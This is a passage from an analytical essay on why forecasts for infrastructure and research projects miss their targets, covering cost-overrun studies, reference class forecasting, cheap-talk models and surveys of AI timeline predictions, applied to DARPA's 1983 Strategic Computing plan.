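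The article also describes forecasts that are hard to classify as either errors or lies. In 1987 the company building the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The company had in effect given investors a best case. The World Bank had seen so many estimates like this that it called the practice the "Everything Goes According to Plan" principle. Kahn likewise asked his specialists to assume appropriate funding, and DARPA described no spare time for delays. Best-case dates mislead only readers who think they are the likely ones, but DARPA did little to prevent that misunderstanding.

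### Honest ways to get the same overruns

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed why honest forecasting errors need not balance out among the projects chosen for construction. Suppose that ten railways would each cost $100 million, and that honest engineers estimate five at $80 million and five at $120 million, so the average estimate is correct. A government that can afford five picks those with the lower estimates, and all five overrun by 25 per cent. The other five would have come in under their estimates, but they are never built, so they don't appear in the statistics.

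Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large this effect could be, using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors with no overall bias, and selected the 100 schemes that then looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the selected schemes cost about 15 per cent more than estimated. With a standard deviation of 50 per cent, the overrun was about 30 per cent, close to the average Flyvbjerg had found. The effect would last as long as the errors stayed as large, which might explain why estimates had not improved in 70 years. Eliasson and Fosgerau accepted that deception happens, and wrote that they could refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

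Selection may have had some influence in 1983. A field whose leaders happened to be too optimistic would have looked readier than it was, and DARPA would have been more likely to choose it. This explanation fits machine vision less well, because DARPA chose it even though Kahn had put image understanding in the least ready of his three groups.

Other critics argued that changes of scope explain some overruns. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, became more expensive partly because its builders added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences that weren't in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answered that promoters routinely leave such things out at first to keep the price down. Two critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, objected to the starting figure used to measure overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about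 Cost Overrun* that the right figure depends on the question. Someone judging a builder should use the contract price, and someone asking whether politicians were well informed should use the estimate they had when they decided. This is a sensible rule for measuring an overrun, but it doesn't show whether an item such as a fence was left out deliberately, overlooked or requested later by neighbours.

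It can also be hard to tell when politicians really decide to build something. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish schemes from their first appearance in the national plan. The average estimate rose by almost 60 per cent before a scheme was ready to start, although half rose by 20 per cent or less. For projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4 per cent above the estimate at the formal go-ahead. But the government hardly ever cancelled a scheme once it was in the plan, so the real decision came years before the go-ahead, when nobody had settled the design or tested the soil.

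The October plan has the same timing problem. Cooper was discussing $50 million with committee staff in April 1983, six months before DARPA published dates for vision and speech, and Battista already wanted to give him more. Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, found in Norwegian research on transport planning that approval usually depended on institutions in which politicians played a key role, and that planners' analyses were often ignored. If Congress behaved similarly, the dates may have mattered less to the first year's funding than Cooper believed.

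### Deception and optimism

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even after seeing similar tasks run late. A forecaster who commits it believes the forecast, while one who engages in strategic misrepresentation privately expects the work to take longer. Both lead to missed dates, so a historian needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as private letters, internal schedules or signs that the forecaster was quietly preparing for a delay.

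In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause, but by 2018 he was calling "behavioral bias" the root cause, and Eliasson reads his later papers as blaming mainly optimism. Yet in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg still expects strategic misrepresentation to dominate in very large projects, where political pressure is high and promoters compete for scarce funds. Some of his critics accept neither version of his account. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy as a general explanation rests on flawed methods.

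*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes a grey area between lying and error. People who want a project to go ahead may convince themselves of figures that suit it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and they may not know how sincere they are being. This seems more likely to be true of many of Kahn's specialists than plain lying or error. Kahn's own case is odder, because he supplied dates despite thinking that nobody honestly could. He may have thought every date was possible and still have known that the finished plan made them look more certain than he believed they were.

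The best remedy depends on whether a bad forecast was a lie or a sincere mistake. Penalties may deter lying but do little to prevent sincere mistakes. Better data on past projects would help forecasters avoid those mistakes, though a liar can ignore the data.

### Reference class forecasting

The usual correction for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster starts from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, give three steps:

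1. Find a relevant class of past projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their results.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Suppose a fifth of past railway projects overran their budgets by more than 60 per cent. A planner who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget would then add 60 per cent to the cost estimate, without having to guess what will go wrong.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described working with a group that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how other groups had done. He recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's. The group took eight years. Nobody made these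 estimates to win a grant, so a schedule can be badly wrong even without pressure to win funding.

Eliasson cites a study finding that cost overruns fell after the British government adopted the method. But he notes that adding the same percentage to every railway's cost estimate makes the total budget more realistic without changing how the railways rank, so a government may still build the wrong ones.

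In 1983 DARPA would have had trouble choosing which past projects to compare its plan with. The speech projects that missed their benchmarks in the 1970s would have been a reason for caution. DARPA's computing projects as a whole would have looked much better, since they included the ARPANET. The parallel computer that Cooper had commissioned at Goddard, which took more than six years, was a fair precedent for the hardware, but nobody had finished anything like a program that could drive across open country. DARPA could still have reported what share of its earlier deadlines researchers had met, which would have been useful to readers even without a perfect match.

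### How much an interested adviser can credibly say

Reference classes help when the forecaster doesn't know the answer. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much an adviser can communicate when the adviser knows the answer but wants something slightly different from the person who has to decide.

In this model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a requested budget that a programme deserves, and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The decision maker wants to grant exactly the true share, while the adviser wants the true share plus a small positive bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what the decision maker grants. The adviser can claim any number without penalty, and nobody can check the claim.

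The adviser can't credibly report an exact number. If the decision maker believed every number, the adviser would add *b* to it. The decision maker would expect this and subtract *b*, so the adviser would add more, and so on. But the adviser can credibly report that the truth lies in a certain range, as long as the ranges are so wide that claiming the next one up would get the adviser far too much.

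Take two neighbouring ranges, one from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. Hearing only the range, the decision maker grants its midpoint. An adviser who knows that the truth is exactly *y* wants *y* + *b*, and must be equally content with either message, so *y* + *b* has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4

Rearranging gives *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4*b*.

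With a bias of 1/20, each range is 1/5 longer than the last. If the first of three has length *L*, then *L* + (*L* + 1/5) + (*L* + 2/5) = 1, and *L* is 2/15. The cut-offs fall at 2/15 and 7/15:

| Message | True share | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

Four ranges would require 4*L* + 6/5 = 1, which makes *L* negative, so this adviser can use at most three. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the general formula for *N* messages, which puts cut-off number *i* at *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*i* − *N*). With two messages, the first range has length (1 − 4*b*)/2, which falls to zero when the bias *b* reaches 1/4. At that bias or higher, the decision maker learns nothing and grants one half whatever the adviser says.

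A small bias does limited damage. With three messages, the decision maker's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 for someone who hears nothing, a reduction of four-fifths. However, the high message covers more than half of all cases, while the low one covers about an eighth. An agency that wants money therefore gives more precise information when it admits that a field is unready than when it is enthusiastic, because enthusiasm could mean almost anything from fair to excellent prospects.

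The model fits 1983 only in part, because DARPA's dated goals could be checked later and the agency had a reputation to protect with the committees it faced every year. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies advisers who are penalized for false statements, and they can convey more than the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines the same conflict between parties who deal with each other repeatedly, so an adviser can lose future trust. The penalty for false statements and the risk of losing trust should both make a dated goal more believable than a general claim that AI is ready. But both were weaker than they look, because Cooper and Kahn left so soon.

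A more serious difference is that the adviser in the model knows the truth, while nobody at DARPA knew when machine vision would work. The decision maker in the model also knows the size of the adviser's bias and corrects for it. A member of Congress could guess that DARPA wanted a larger budget, but could not tell whether this desire had moved a date by one year or ten.

### Promises that become requirements

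A research forecast can change its own chances of coming true, because it attracts money and people to the work. The field that studies this effect is called the sociology of expectations. Crawford and Sobel's model leaves the effect out, because its adviser describes a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone says.

One of the founding works on forecasts made to win funding is Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argues that promises turn into requirements. Researchers describe what a technology could do, a sponsor funds them on that basis, and the description then becomes a specification they have to meet. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that a successful promise makes a technology look necessary and coordinates the many people whose help it needs. Nerlich (2017) explains in a blog post that people who portray a future persuade others to invest in it, and the investment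 helps bring it about.

Strategic Computing followed this sequence closely. In the autumn of 1983, a specialist answering Kahn was giving an opinion about what might be possible. Two years later, an engineer at Martin Marietta had to make a vehicle drive down a road at ten kilometres an hour. The promise about speech recognition probably helped to make itself come true, whereas the vehicle's milestones led engineers to favour whatever would work at the next demonstration.

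Brown and Michael (2003) note in *A Sociology of Expectations* that disappointed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the reputation of a profession or an industry, with biotechnology as their main example. However, Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a shortage of money, too much legislation or an unready society, and their own credibility goes unexamined. DARPA's condition of "appropriate" funding likewise made it possible to blame a shortage of money.

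It is hard to think of a result that would count against this theory of expectations, because a promise that comes true shows their power and one that fails shows the risks of raising them. The theory is more useful as a warning about how to judge forecasts. If DARPA's money helped researchers reach the 1988 speech goal on time, their success does not show that speech recognition would have arrived by 1988 without the plan.

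### The hiding hand

If promises can help to produce results, a forecast that is too hopeful may sometimes be better than an accurate one. Albert Hirschman, an economist who studied development projects, argued this in 1967. In his view, planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve problems. An accurate view of the difficulties would have stopped them from starting, but once committed, they find solutions that nobody foresaw, and the project turns out as well as they had hoped or better. Hirschman called this the principle of the hiding hand, because something "beneficially hides difficulties from us". One of his favourite examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan.

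Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea of the hiding hand on 2,062 projects from 104 countries, compared with his 11. They reasoned that if he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceeded theirs. On average, costs were 39 per cent above estimates and benefits were 10 per cent below. Of the 327 projects for which they had both figures, only 22 per cent fit the pattern Hirschman described. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark did fit this pattern, costing 45 per cent more than planned but bringing 90 per cent more benefits.

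Flyvbjerg defended the test in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018). He noted that one of his critics had cited the Karnaphuli mill as a success, while another had called it a "disastrous development failure". Several more of the projects Hirschman counted as successes failed soon after he finished studying them.

The test is convincing for public works, but it measures only whether a project did as well as its planners forecast, and a project that fell short may still have been worth building. If a railway was forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but actually cost 150 and brought 180, it counts against Hirschman even though it left the public better off.

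Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured benefits by use in the first year, such as traffic on a new road, and found that this was a good guide to later years. It would be a poor guide for research, because some of the most useful results, such as e-mail and DART, were unplanned. Returns on research can also be very uneven, so if the hiding hand worked in 22 per cent of projects, one of them might be valuable enough to cover the cost of all the others. Someone defending the October plan could reasonably argue this, but they would need to estimate what the same money would have achieved under a more candid plan. Brooks thought in 1984 that it would have achieved more.

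### Predictions about AI

The studies above cover construction projects, but researchers have also collected forecasts about AI, mostly from people who were answering a questionnaire and had no budget at stake. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. They found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, with both groups tending to predict it would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

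Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among people at conferences on general AI and 2050 among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, only 29 of whom replied. The group most committed to building such machines gave the earlier date. Having a stake in the goal may have shortened their forecasts, but they may also have chosen the work because they thought the goal was near, or have known more about it.

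More recent surveys show that expert opinion can shift considerably for reasons other than researchers' interests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the median in the latest large expert survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. AI researchers' interests can hardly have changed that much in a year. Prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power gave dates in the 2030s, although the forecasts did not all use the same definition of the goal.

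None of this evidence isolates the effect of funding on forecasts. A better test would compare researchers' forecasts in grant proposals with the forecasts they give in an anonymous survey about the same capability in the same year.

### From railways to research

The incentives Flyvbjerg describes apply fairly well to DARPA. An agency competing for scarce money gains from an attractive forecast, and the forecaster has often moved on by the time anyone can check it. The size of the error does not apply at all. Strategic Computing stayed roughly within DARPA's cost estimates, so a study of cost overruns would have recorded it as a success, although it fell short on the capabilities. The figures on disappointing benefits are therefore a closer comparison, but counting passengers is much easier than measuring how well a program understands a paragraph.

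Engineers also know how to build a railway before they start. The worst likely result is one that opens late, costs too much and has too few passengers. A research goal may need a method that nobody has invented, and then adding a percentage to the schedule won't correct the forecast. If a reader in 1983 had extended the seven years to DARPA's 1990 vehicle goals by 45 per cent, the average cost overrun for railways, the new date would have been 1993. That would have been six years too late for the planned road speed, which Dickmanns's van passed in 1987, and twelve years too early for reliable driving across desert tracks, which took until 2005.

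Outside review is a more promising practice to borrow. Eliasson cites research showing that Norway greatly reduced its overruns after it began sending early cost estimates to external reviewers. The Defense Science Board's task force was a kind of reviewer for DARPA, but Cooper was paying for its study, and its report came too late to affect the decision to start the program.
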